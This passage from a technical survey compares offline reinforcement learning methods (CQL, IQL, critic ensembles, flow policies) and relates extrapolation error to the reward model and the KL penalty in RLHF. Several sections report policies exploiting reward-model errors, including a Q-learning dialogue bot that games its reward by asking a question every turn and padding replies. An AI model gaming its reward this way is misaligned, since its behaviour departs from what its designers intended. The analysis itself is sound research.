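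*BRAC+* also changes how the critic learns, which complicates the comparison. It penalises Q-values that change steeply with the action, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the data. Without this penalty, the Q-values diverged on three of the six datasets, even though a constraint kept the policy near the data. As in the one-state example, a network can repeatedly raise its estimates for recorded actions and nearby ones together. A policy constraint limits which actions enter the backups, but it does not always prevent this.

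### Datasets whose behaviour varies between states

Singh and colleagues call data heteroskedastic when the variety of recorded actions differs greatly between states, as in their maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. This variety differs much less between states in the standard D4RL datasets.

The maze data show why using a single penalty weight is a problem for AWR. In the rooms, the behaviour policy goes in the wrong direction 80% of the time. If the other four actions are equally likely, the correct action has a probability of 5%. To make the correct action more likely than the wrong one, AWR must give it more than 16 times the weight, so their advantages must differ by more than 2.8λ. A λ small enough for that in the rooms also makes the policy sensitive to small errors in the hallways, where it should copy the data.

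ReDS, a reweighting method, approximates a support constraint by modifying CQL. CQL raises the Q-values of recorded actions, including bad actions that are common in the data. ReDS finds these bad actions by reversing the sign of the advantage in AWR's formula, which gives more weight to recorded actions with lower advantages. It then lowers their Q-values along with those of the policy's own actions.

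Singh and colleagues tested this on new AntMaze datasets. In the "noisy" datasets, the amount of random variation differs across the maze, and in the "biased" ones the behaviour policy prefers certain directions in certain places. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation, across states, of the divergence between a CQL policy and the behaviour policy. It was 18 for the noisy data and 9 for the biased data, compared with 2 for the standard D4RL mazes.

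| Maze and dataset | BEAR | EDAC | IQL | CQL | CQL with ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, noisy | 0 | 0 | 44 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium, biased | 0 | 0 | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| Large, noisy | 0 | 0 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| Large, biased | 0 | 0 | 41 | 50 | 45 |

ReDS improved CQL by 18 and 11 points on the noisy data, but made little difference or did slightly worse on the biased data. When a robot arm learned from camera images, ReDS again helped when the data was uneven. Success at placing an object in a tray rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, and success at a hard sorting task rose from 6.1% to 23.1%. In an easier sorting task, where the measure of unevenness was much lower, success barely changed, from 31.2% to 31.4%.

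Comparing CQL with and without ReDS isolates the effect of the reweighting better than the comparisons between whole algorithms. However, the researchers built the datasets to have the property they were studying, and they picked the best point in each training run by testing policies in the environment. The maze results are averages over only three runs.

BEAR and EDAC, which Singh and colleagues also class as support constraints, scored zero in all four mazes. The researchers took the settings for every method from the corresponding D4RL tasks, so BEAR and EDAC might have done better with more tuning. Still, their scores make it hard to attribute the success of ReDS to support constraints in general, and how a method approximates the support seems to matter a great deal.

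### Flow policies

A policy whose action distribution has a single peak cannot represent both ways around an obstacle, however well the constraint works. Recent methods use diffusion or flow models, which can represent several peaks. One of them, ReFORM by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a policy within the support by limiting the noise that its flow model receives.

To train the flow model to imitate the data, they pair random noise z from a ball of fixed radius with a recorded action a. At a random time t between 0 and 1, the point between them is

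x_t = (1 − t)z + ta

The network takes this point, the time and the state as inputs and learns to predict the direction a − z. To generate an action, it starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1.

The second network, which learns to supply noise that leads to high Q-values, is also a flow. If its path reaches the edge of the ball, the path reflects back inside. In one dimension, with a ball from −1 to 1, a step that would end at 1.2 ends at 0.8 instead. Clipping would move it, and every other step past 1, to 1. Earlier methods also steer a generative model's noise, but some cap its size at a fixed maximum, which has a similar effect to a penalty weight. Zhang and colleagues found that performance was sensitive to this maximum and that the best value differed between tasks.

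The ReFORM paper tests its method on 40 OGBench tasks with data of varying quality. ReFORM used the same hyperparameters for every task, while the competing methods, which also used flow policies, had theirs tuned by hand. This addresses a weakness of older comparisons, in which a method's success often depended on tuning it in the simulator. Because all the methods used flow policies, ReFORM's advantage is less likely to come from a more expressive policy than it would be in a comparison with BEAR or BRAC. The methods still differ in more than the constraint, so the experiment does not isolate the constraint's effect.

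Zhang and colleagues report their main result as a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of results at or above each possible score. ReFORM's curve was above those of the other methods, but a method can have the highest curve without winning every task. If one method scores 50 and 90 on two tasks and another scores 80 and 40, the first method has the higher curve despite scoring 30 points lower on the first task.

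## Benchmark comparisons of value-regularisation methods

BEAR, BRAC and similar methods mainly constrain the policy, while value regularisation changes how the critic learns. Conservative Q-learning lowers the critic's estimates for actions that the dataset covers poorly, while implicit Q-learning trains the critic without evaluating actions outside the dataset. Ensemble methods train several critics and lower an action's estimated value when the critics' estimates differ.

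### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's loss. At each recorded state s, conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

λ { E_{a∼π}[Q(s,a)] − E_{a∼π_b}[Q(s,a)] } + ½ E_{a∼π_b}[(Q(s,a) − y(s,a))²]

where y(s,a) is the target from the Bellman backup. The first average lowers the estimates of actions the policy favours, and the second raises those of recorded actions. The squared error pulls recorded actions back towards their targets. If each action has its own entry in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

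Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − λ [π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1]

Suppose action A makes up 90% of the data and has a target of 1, action B makes up 10% and has a target of 3, and the policy takes B 80% of the time. With λ = 0.5, B's estimate falls by 0.5 × (8 − 1) = 3.5, to −0.5, and A's rises by 0.39, to 1.39. A's estimate is now higher than B's, so the next policy update favours A.

The main version of CQL replaces the first average with log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), a smooth approximation of the highest estimate. This pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest current estimates. If two actions have estimates of 1 and 3, the one at 3 receives 88% of the downward push, regardless of the policy.

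### What the lower bound covers

A's new estimate of 1.39 is above its target, so CQL can overestimate individual actions. CQL's guarantee applies to the average estimate over the policy's actions, which falls from 2.6 to −0.12 in the example. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability this average is at most the policy's true value in every recorded state. The required λ shrinks as the number of records grows.

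Leaving out the second average gives a lower bound for every action separately, but the estimates are then lower than they need to be.

The proof assumes that every action appears in the data at every recorded state, although missing actions are the main problem in offline learning. For an action with no records, the loss has no squared-error term to stop the value estimate from falling. In a neural network, shared weights link that estimate to the estimates for recorded actions, but the paper extends its guarantees only to linear models and some very wide networks.

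### CQL as a density constraint

In the example, the policy's average fell by 2.72, which is λ times the χ² divergence of 5.44 between the policy and the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this. The policy with the highest expected value under its own CQL estimates is the one that maximises

(return in the environment built from the batch) − [λ/(1 − γ)] E_s[χ²(π‖π_b)]

where the average is over the states the policy visits in that environment. This is why Singh and colleagues class CQL as a density constraint, although it places no explicit limit on the policy.

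With the two actions above, the best policy by this measure takes B only 28% of the time, even though B's target is 2 points higher than A's. Both actions are in the data, so a support constraint with ε at or below 0.1 would let the policy take B every time.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also derives the χ² gap. In its experiments on mixtures of random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, CQL did worse as the share of random data rose. A χ² penalty would have this effect because it holds the policy near the random actions, but a shortage of expert data could also have contributed.

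### Measured value errors and benchmark scores

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues also compared the value each algorithm predicted for its policy with the discounted return the policy earned. The table gives the prediction minus the actual return on Hopper, so a positive number is an overestimate.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL, bound on every action | BEAR | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
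| Medium | −7 | −157 | 4 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
| Medium-replay | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |

CQL underestimated the policy's value on all three datasets, as the theory predicts. BEAR's policy constraint prevented the exploding value estimates that occurred with two unconstrained critics, but BEAR still overestimated by a large margin on the medium-replay data.

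CQL's reported D4RL scores are also far above those of the policy constraints on mixed data, though some of these comparisons are doubtful. On Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, the CQL paper reports 98.7 for CQL and 10.8 for the best policy constraint. But all five baseline scores in that row are identical to those for Walker2d's medium-replay dataset, which suggests a copying error. *BRAC+* lists 81.6 for BRAC on the same task. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, BEAR scores 4.0 in the CQL paper and 96.3 in *BRAC+*.

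The AntMaze results are more convincing. In the two medium and two large mazes, BEAR and BRAC scored 0 except for one score of 8 for BEAR, while CQL scored between 15 and 61. CQL adjusted λ automatically during training on these tasks. The baseline scores came from the D4RL benchmark paper, so the methods did not have equal tuning budgets.

### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a critic without ever evaluating an unrecorded action. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) adds a second network, V(s), which takes only the state as input and estimates the value of the better recorded actions there. It minimises the expectile loss over recorded pairs:

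L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, the loss is ordinary squared error, and V(s) settles at the mean. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V(s) is too low as when it is too high, so V(s) settles above the mean.

In the three-action example, L, R and X have estimates of 0, 1 and 5 and make up 89.9%, 10% and 0.1% of the data. V then depends on τ as follows:

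| τ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.105 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 2.55 | 4.56 |

Kostrikov and colleagues proved that V approaches the highest value in the support, here 5, as τ approaches 1. In practice, they used τ = 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for AntMaze, because values close to 1 make training harder.

At those settings, an action's frequency strongly affects V. With τ = 0.9, the estimate for X adds only about 0.02 to V. This helps if X is really worth −5, but V would be just as low if X were really worth 5. The theorem describes a support constraint, but the algorithm used in practice also discounts rare actions, as a density constraint does.

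The critic then learns by ordinary squared error, with this target for each recorded pair:

r(s,a) + γV(s′)

IQL trains V as a separate network because an expectile taken directly over the targets would overvalue actions that sometimes lead to good states by chance. If an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, its average outcome is 5, but the expectile of its outcomes at τ = 0.9 is 9. IQL therefore applies the expectile only to differences between actions and uses the squared error to average over the random next states.

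No step evaluates Q at an unseen action, because V has no action input and the loss uses Q only at recorded pairs. In the one-state example, this would stop the runaway growth, because V would equal the estimate for the recorded action.

IQL still extrapolates between states, because when states are continuous, fitting V means comparing actions recorded in similar states. A separate step trains the policy with AWR's weighted imitation, and Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that this implicitly constrains the policy towards the data.

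### IQL, CQL and the policy constraints

These averages come from the scores that Kostrikov and colleagues report for nine D4RL locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets:

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best 10% of trajectories | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| AWAC | 50.1 | 18.0 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| One-step algorithm | 76.1 | 20.9 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

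On locomotion tasks, CQL and IQL score only slightly higher than TD3+BC or even selective imitation. Their lead is much larger in AntMaze, where few recorded trajectories go efficiently from start to goal, so a learner has to join parts of different ones. In the medium and large mazes, IQL averaged 57, CQL 36, TD3+BC 3 and the one-step algorithm 0.1.

This qualifies the earlier result that one round of policy improvement was often better than many. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the reason with a small U-shaped maze and a dataset of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step algorithm learns the values of the mostly random behaviour policy, which shrink so quickly with distance from the goal that they hardly guide the policy, whereas IQL can propagate the reward back through only the good steps.

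The methods in the comparison were not tuned equally. IQL used one group of settings for all the locomotion tasks and another for all the mazes. The scores for TD3+BC and the one-step algorithm came from the researchers who developed those methods, and the one-step results were obtained with quite different network and batch sizes.

Implementation details can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed IQL's implementation one choice at a time. Five of the changes, including a different policy learning rate, a higher τ and no reward normalisation, each cut its total score by 14% to 17%. By comparison, the gap between IQL and CQL on locomotion is under 1%.

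### Ensembles of critics

Critics that start from different random weights tend to agree on the values of recorded actions, because training gives them the same targets there, but they can disagree on other actions. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) uses this disagreement as the only protection against extrapolation error. Its SAC-N method trains N critics and uses the lowest estimate both in Bellman backups and to improve the policy. It has no policy constraint and no model of π_b.

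If the critics' estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest averages about m − 0.6σ for two critics, m − 1.6σ for ten and m − 3.0σ for 500. Adding critics therefore strengthens the penalty, but each additional critic adds much less as their number grows. On HalfCheetah, An and colleagues found that random actions received a much larger penalty than actions from the behaviour policy.

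The approach fails when the critics make the same mistake. Suppose three critics all value a recorded action at 0, and their estimates rise by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 per unit of distance from it in some direction. An action two units away then gets estimates of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The lowest is only 0.2 below the average, so this action looks better than the recorded one even if its true value is −5.

An and colleagues prove that when the critics' slopes are closely aligned, there is always some direction away from the data in which the critics barely disagree. This can make a very large ensemble necessary, as on Hopper, where SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics. Consistent with this, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues found that the lowest of 20 critics still overestimated Hopper values by thousands or more.

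EDAC, a second method from An and colleagues, penalises critics whose gradients point in similar directions, and it needed fewer than 50 critics on Hopper. Across 18 locomotion datasets, SAC-N averaged 84.5 and EDAC 85.2, compared with 73.7 for CQL in An and colleagues' reproduction and 49.9 for behaviour cloning. SAC-N and EDAC both chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did.

The advantage does not hold on every task. With only 5,000 recorded steps of a robot hand turning a pen, SAC-N scored 9.5, behaviour cloning 25.8 and EDAC 52.1. But EDAC scored zero in the four uneven mazes that Singh and colleagues built.

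Dropout uses less compute to make predictions disagree. It switches off different random parts of a single network for each prediction. But the predictions come from largely the same weights, so they may easily share an error.

### When a pessimistic target raises an estimate

SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics on one shared target, computed from the lowest estimate. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) show in *Why So Pessimistic?* that sharing a pessimistic target can make estimates more optimistic. They analyse targets equal to the critics' mean minus their standard deviation.

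The problem comes from generalisation between actions. Suppose the critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for action A and 1 for action B, and that a drop of 1 in the training target that depends on B raises the network's prediction for A by 0.8. With γ = 0.9, pessimism about B lowers that target by 0.9, which raises the prediction for A by 0.72. Subtracting A's own standard deviation of 0.1 leaves A with a bonus of 0.62.

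If each critic instead uses its own estimate in its target, the critics' disagreement about B carries over into their estimates for A. Assuming the two disagreements are independent, the standard deviation for A becomes √(0.1² + 0.72²), or about 0.73, and the algorithm subtracts all of it. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that independent targets can never turn the penalty into a bonus in this way. Shared targets produced a bonus in 221 of their 1,000 simulations with random data and linear critics.

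MSG, the method proposed by Ghasemipour and colleagues, uses independent targets and did much better than earlier methods on AntMaze. Shared targets might therefore help explain EDAC's scores of zero in the uneven mazes, though Singh and colleagues did not test this. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that share parts of their networks to save compute, which were competitive on easy tasks but failed on hard ones.

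Even with independent targets, an ensemble can't reveal an error that every critic shares. Independent targets guarantee an estimate below the ensemble's average, which may be far too high.

### Value learning and policy extraction

IQL learns its values first and then derives a policy from them, so researchers can vary the two steps separately. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, varying the amount of training data for the critic and the policy across 15,488 training runs in eight environments.

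They compared three ways of extracting a policy from the same critic:

- AWR, the method IQL uses.
- DDPG+BC, which trains the policy much as TD3+BC does.
- SfBC, which samples actions from an imitation of the data and takes the one with the highest estimate.

The table shows some of the scores, averaged over all dataset sizes. "Behaviour values" are value estimates for the behaviour policy, as in the one-step algorithm. The ExORL datasets come from policies that explored widely without pursuing the task.

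| Task and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL Walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| ExORL Walker, behaviour values | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| ExORL Cheetah, IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| ExORL Cheetah, behaviour values | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Kitchen, behaviour values | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| Large AntMaze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large AntMaze, behaviour values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

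On ExORL Walker, changing the critic hardly affected the score, while replacing AWR with DDPG+BC nearly doubled it. DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic. Large AntMaze was the main case where the critic mattered more.

Park and colleagues suggest several reasons for AWR's weakness. It can only blend recorded actions, so it cannot move to an action outside their range that the critic rates slightly higher. A few records can dominate its training, since a weight of e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times a weight of e². In low-data tests, AWR with strong weighting overfitted badly. Because every weight is positive, AWR also trains the policy to imitate bad recorded actions to some degree.

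*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* also examined where trained policies go wrong. For six D4RL tasks, it measured the squared distance between an IQL policy's actions and an expert's while the policy continued to learn online. In many tasks, the distance fell only in states the policy itself visited and stayed flat in states from the dataset. The policy had already learned about as much as it could in familiar states, and its mistakes were in unfamiliar ones. Adjusting each action slightly towards a higher value estimate at test time, without retraining, improved the results on many tasks.

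These findings do not make extrapolation error unimportant. None of the study's critics used unrecorded actions in training, and all three extraction methods kept the policy near the data in some way. The study shows what limits performance once those protections are in place. It does not cover CQL or SAC-N, where the policy influences the critic throughout training. The researchers also tuned each extraction method separately for every amount of data, which requires a simulator.

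The relative importance of backups and policy extraction may differ when the policy influences the critic. In Choi, Cho and Hong's experiments with chains of actors, more cautious backups seemed to contribute more than better extraction when the constraint was loose.

### Scores and the accuracy of values

A D4RL score measures how well a policy acts, and a policy can act well even when its value estimates are inaccurate. Adding 50 to the estimate for every action in a state, for example, doesn't change how the actions rank. CQL's estimates on Hopper's medium-expert data were 43 too low, yet its reported score was 111. Conversely, the copied Atari agent played badly even though its predictions were accurate on average.

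A low score may reflect the policy extraction step more than the critic, as Park and colleagues' results on ExORL Walker show. A high locomotion score does not require a good critic, since selective imitation does almost as well without one. High AntMaze scores are better evidence that a critic has learned something useful, because imitation does poorly there.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues compared predictions with simulated returns, which tests accuracy more directly but covers only the actions the final policy takes. This comparison can't detect an inflated estimate for an action that the policy avoids because of its constraint, although the policy might take that action, and reveal the error, under a looser constraint.

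## Which parts of the offline problem reappear in RLHF

Each main part of the offline problem has a counterpart in RLHF, but some counterparts behave differently. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains.

| Part | Offline control | Ordinary RLHF | How far the match holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Recorded states, actions, rewards and next states | Pairs of responses, each with a human choice | Only the reward model depends on it. The policy trains on fresh text |
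| Behaviour policy | Whatever took the recorded actions | Whatever wrote the compared responses | Good, though it is often a mixture of models and people |
| Learned value | Q-function, trained towards its own estimates | Reward model, trained on human choices, and a critic, trained on the policy's own text | Partial. The reward model extrapolates but does not bootstrap |
| Untried action | An action with no record in that state | A response unlike those people compared | Good, but nearly every response is new |
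| Constraint | Distance from π_b, or membership of its support | KL divergence from π_ref | Partial, because π_ref may not have written the data |

A preference dataset lacks almost every possible response, whereas a robot dataset may lack a few actions in a given state. In the style experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, GPT-2 generated 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ continuations. A run with 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each covered 20,000 of them. A policy limited to recorded responses could only repeat them, so RLHF depends on new responses being similar enough to the compared ones for the reward model to score them correctly.

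### Where the error sits

PPO, the usual optimiser, trains a critic to estimate the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran PPO for a million episodes, with 256 or 512 new summaries in each batch, so the critic learned from text that the current policy had just written. As in online reinforcement learning, when the policy acts on an overestimate, the reward it receives soon corrects the critic.

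PPO still bootstraps to some extent, because its estimate for each token blends the reward the policy received with the critic's estimates at later tokens. With the settings that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward model's score has a direct weight of 9% at the first token of a 48-token summary, rising to 100% at the last. But the critic's estimates are for text the policy wrote, and PPO never searches for the token with the highest estimate. That search started the runaway growth in the one-state example. Some newer methods have no critic and estimate the expected reward from sampled responses, as He, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*.

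Newly generated text corrects the critic only towards the reward model's score, and nothing corrects the reward model, so extrapolation error in RLHF is mainly error in the reward. Liu and colleagues note that many methods treat the whole response as one action. In that case there is no next state, and the error recursion of Kumar and colleagues reduces to the reward model's own error.

This error does not compound as it does in Q-learning. A frozen reward model that overrates a response by 5% still overrates it by 5% throughout training. The harm grows because training makes the policy produce that response more often. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that responses outside the reward model's training data became more common as training went on, and that the reward model scored them less accurately.

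### Q-learning from logged dialogue

Extrapolation error can compound again when a Q-function learns from logged text. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next token, and each backup uses an estimated value for the token after that. Snell and colleagues introduced implicit language Q-learning in 2022, which trains such a Q-function by adapting IQL, a method that never evaluates an unrecorded action.

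In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already tried Q-learning on logged conversations, with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. Their data contained 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. The reward came mostly from users' reactions, such as positive sentiment, laughter and the length of the conversation.

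Their method, KL-control, subtracts λ times the KL divergence from a pre-trained language model p. The penalty enters the Q-function as well as the policy. In one version, the value of the next state is

V(s′) = λ log Σ_a p(a|s′) exp(Q(s′,a)/λ)

In the three-action example with λ = 1, ordinary Q-learning would back up 5, the inflated estimate for the rare action X, whereas this formula gives 0.28. A large enough error still inflates the result, since an estimate of 50 for X would give 43.

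Jaques and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It favours tokens that are realistic and likely to be in the data, and it keeps the policy's output varied, which matters because dialogue models tend to end up repeating a few replies. They had 90 crowdworkers chat with the trained bots and rate them from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

| Method | Quality | Fluency | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
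| BCQ, adapted to tokens | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.58 |
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| KL-control, ordinary backup | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| KL-control, backup above | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.67 |
| KL-control, backup above, averaged prior | 2.60 | 3.47 | 14.44 |

The KL-control bots did significantly better than the others. They beat the pre-trained model on the reactions they drew from users, but not on quality ratings. The penalty had prevented Q-learning from ruining the model.

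BCQ chooses among tokens sampled from the pre-trained model, so it is closer to a support constraint. Its poor score is weak evidence against support constraints on text, because the adaptation left out the network that adjusts BCQ's candidate actions. Jaques and colleagues think that network may be critical to BCQ's performance.

The results also do not show how much of the damage came from extrapolation error. Part of the reward was for asking questions, which a bot could do regardless of what the user said. The Q-learning bot asked one in every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". A perfectly accurate Q-function could have led to the same behaviour, because the reward described good conversation poorly.

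### From dialogue to preference training

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* took its KL penalty from this work and an earlier paper by Jaques. It used the penalty while training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on a reward learned from human comparisons. People preferred continuations from the model trained with 5,000 comparisons over those from the original model 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

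The paper gives three purposes for the penalty: to keep the outputs varied, to keep the policy where the reward model is valid, and to define part of the task. Labellers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

One of their experiments separates these purposes. They replaced the human labellers with a sentiment classifier and treated its score as the true reward, so a policy trained directly on that score had no reward error to exploit. According to the paper, training without a constraint would still produce incoherent text. Allowing a larger KL divergence raised the reward but made the samples less natural. The penalty was needed here because the reward did not measure coherence.

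They also tested what happens when the reward model's data keep up with the policy. In the online version, people compared new samples throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, all the comparisons used text from the original model. For the style tasks the two did equally well. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, people preferred the online version 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

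We would expect this if the reward model became unreliable as the policy moved away from the reward model's training data. However, results varied considerably between training runs, and repeating runs with human labellers was expensive. The labels were also an imperfect guide to quality. Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries to human-written ones, even though the policy copied whole sentences in 71% of cases on Reddit and 98% on news.

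Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining. Labellers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They set the KL penalty coefficient λ to 0.05 and kept two of the earlier reasons for the penalty, which were to keep outputs varied and to avoid outputs too different from those the reward model had seen in training. When they weakened the penalty far enough, labellers liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted improvement.

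The KL penalty kept almost the same mathematical form, but its purpose changed. Jaques and colleagues used it to limit extrapolation error in a bootstrapped Q-function trained on old conversations, whereas RLHF uses it to discourage the policy from generating new text that the reward model scores unreliably.

### A reference policy that did not write the data

If the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, it should measure distance from whatever wrote the compared responses. The offline style experiments meet this condition because the original GPT-2 was the reference policy and wrote all the continuations that people compared. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons included text from the initial policy, later policies, other baselines and human writers. The mismatch between the reference policy and the source of the data can be larger with public datasets.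 PRISM, Liu and colleagues' running example, contains responses from many language models, and one of its pairs compares Flan-T5-XXL with GPT-4. A developer who trains a different model on PRISM may have a reference policy that wrote none of the data.

Suppose there are three styles of answer. The reference policy uses them 69%, 1% and 30% of the time, while the preference data contain them in proportions of 49.9%, 50% and 0.1%. A policy that always uses the second style has a KL divergence of 4.6 from the reference, although half the data are in that style. A policy that always uses the third style has a divergence of only 1.2, although the reward model was trained on almost no examples of it. The coverage coefficients, which compare each policy with the data, are 2 and 1,000. The KL penalty is therefore almost four times as large for the style that is much better represented in the reward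 model's training data.

Dai and colleagues make a similar criticism. They argue that the KL penalty does not depend on where the reward model is reliable, so a suitable weight is hard to find and the penalty keeps the policy from exploring some responses that the reward model could score reliably.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Jaques and colleagues collected their conversations with more than 40 models whose language varied widely, so their pre-trained model was not the behaviour policy either. They also tried a weighted average of these models as the prior. The total rating was 14.44 with the average and 14.67 with the single model, each with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. This comparison is small and concerns logged dialogue, not a reward model.

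He and colleagues object to a fixed reference for a different reason, that it excludes high-reward responses it considers improbable. They penalise distance from a blend of the reference and the current policy π_t, proportional to π_ref^α × π_t^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. On a helpfulness task, a language-model judge preferred their two versions to standard PPO 59% and 60% of the time.

The blend changes less than it may seem to. If training settles, π_t equals the final policy, and solving their formula for that policy gives

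π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/(αλ))

This is the ordinary KL-penalised optimum with weight αλ instead of λ. The blend may help the optimiser reach a good policy, but a smaller ordinary penalty would have the same optimum.

### Support in a language model

A language model computes next-token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has positive probability and every response is in the support. A finite KL divergence still keeps a policy within the support, but this constraint excludes no responses.

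Dai and colleagues propose a support constraint for RLHF that acts on the value function. They train the reward model to predict the next token in the preference data as well as the score, and treat its predictions as π_b. A token counts as supported if π_b(a|s) > 0. Every other token receives the lowest possible value,

Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ)

where r_min is the lowest reward. Supported tokens keep their ordinary backups, so a policy that uses only supported tokens has the same values as it would without the rule. But taken literally, with a softmax model as π_b, the definition excludes no token, so a usable version needs a threshold above zero.

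The threshold has to apply to tokens, because the probability of any whole response is tiny. A 48-token summary whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. But a token threshold allows unlikely choices to accumulate, as in the corridor where the behaviour policy rarely went forward. If every token has probability 0.01, the summary passes a threshold of 0.01 even though its total probability is 10⁻⁹⁶. A policy that always wrote this summary would have a KL divergence of 221 from π_b.

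Conversely, the same threshold excludes a good answer if it contains one unusual surname whose token has probability 0.0001. In a KL penalty, that token adds at most 9.2 to the log-ratio, which lowers the reward by at most 0.46 at λ = 0.05.

### Fluency, diversity and the Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that a language model would need the KL penalty even if the reward were perfect. Without it, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring response, or those tied for highest. They call this distribution collapse and cite losses of fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation. Better exploration doesn't help, because the collapsed policy is optimal.

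Suppose the reference policy phrases a correct answer one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, and the less common phrasing scores 0.1 points higher. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always uses the higher-scoring phrasing. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, it uses that phrasing 64% of the time.

In the Bayesian reading, the reference policy is the prior, the reward is evidence, and the posterior is the KL-penalised optimum already derived, which training approximates. Evidence can also rule out some responses entirely. If a model swears in 2% of its responses, conditioning on no swearing removes those responses and divides the probability of every other response by 0.98, so their relative proportions stay the same. This is a support constraint on responses, and the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.02.

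Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF succeeds more because of the divergence term than because of reward maximisation. Reinforcement learning without the term leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. This supports using the penalty to preserve a distribution, but it doesn't show that the penalty corrects a wrong reward. In the Bayesian reading, the reward is treated as evidence, so the posterior shifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are imperfect proxies and that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as λ.

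The trained policy may also be some distance from the posterior. In the sentiment experiment with a known reward, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* found a significant gap between the policy and the optimum after two million episodes, though longer training closed most of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the Bayesian result holds when developers limit KL by stopping early instead of adding a penalty. It also treats such results as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

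According to He and colleagues, the penalty is meant to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model and to preserve the reference policy's prior knowledge. InstructGPT's extra training term for ordinary text also helps preserve that knowledge.

When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward to extrapolate, which removes one reason for the KL penalty. The policy can still collapse or lose skills, which the penalty also guards against. He et al. cite work that omits the penalty when rewards are verifiable, and conclude that whether to use it depends on the task.

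## Proofs about KL penalties on a learned reward

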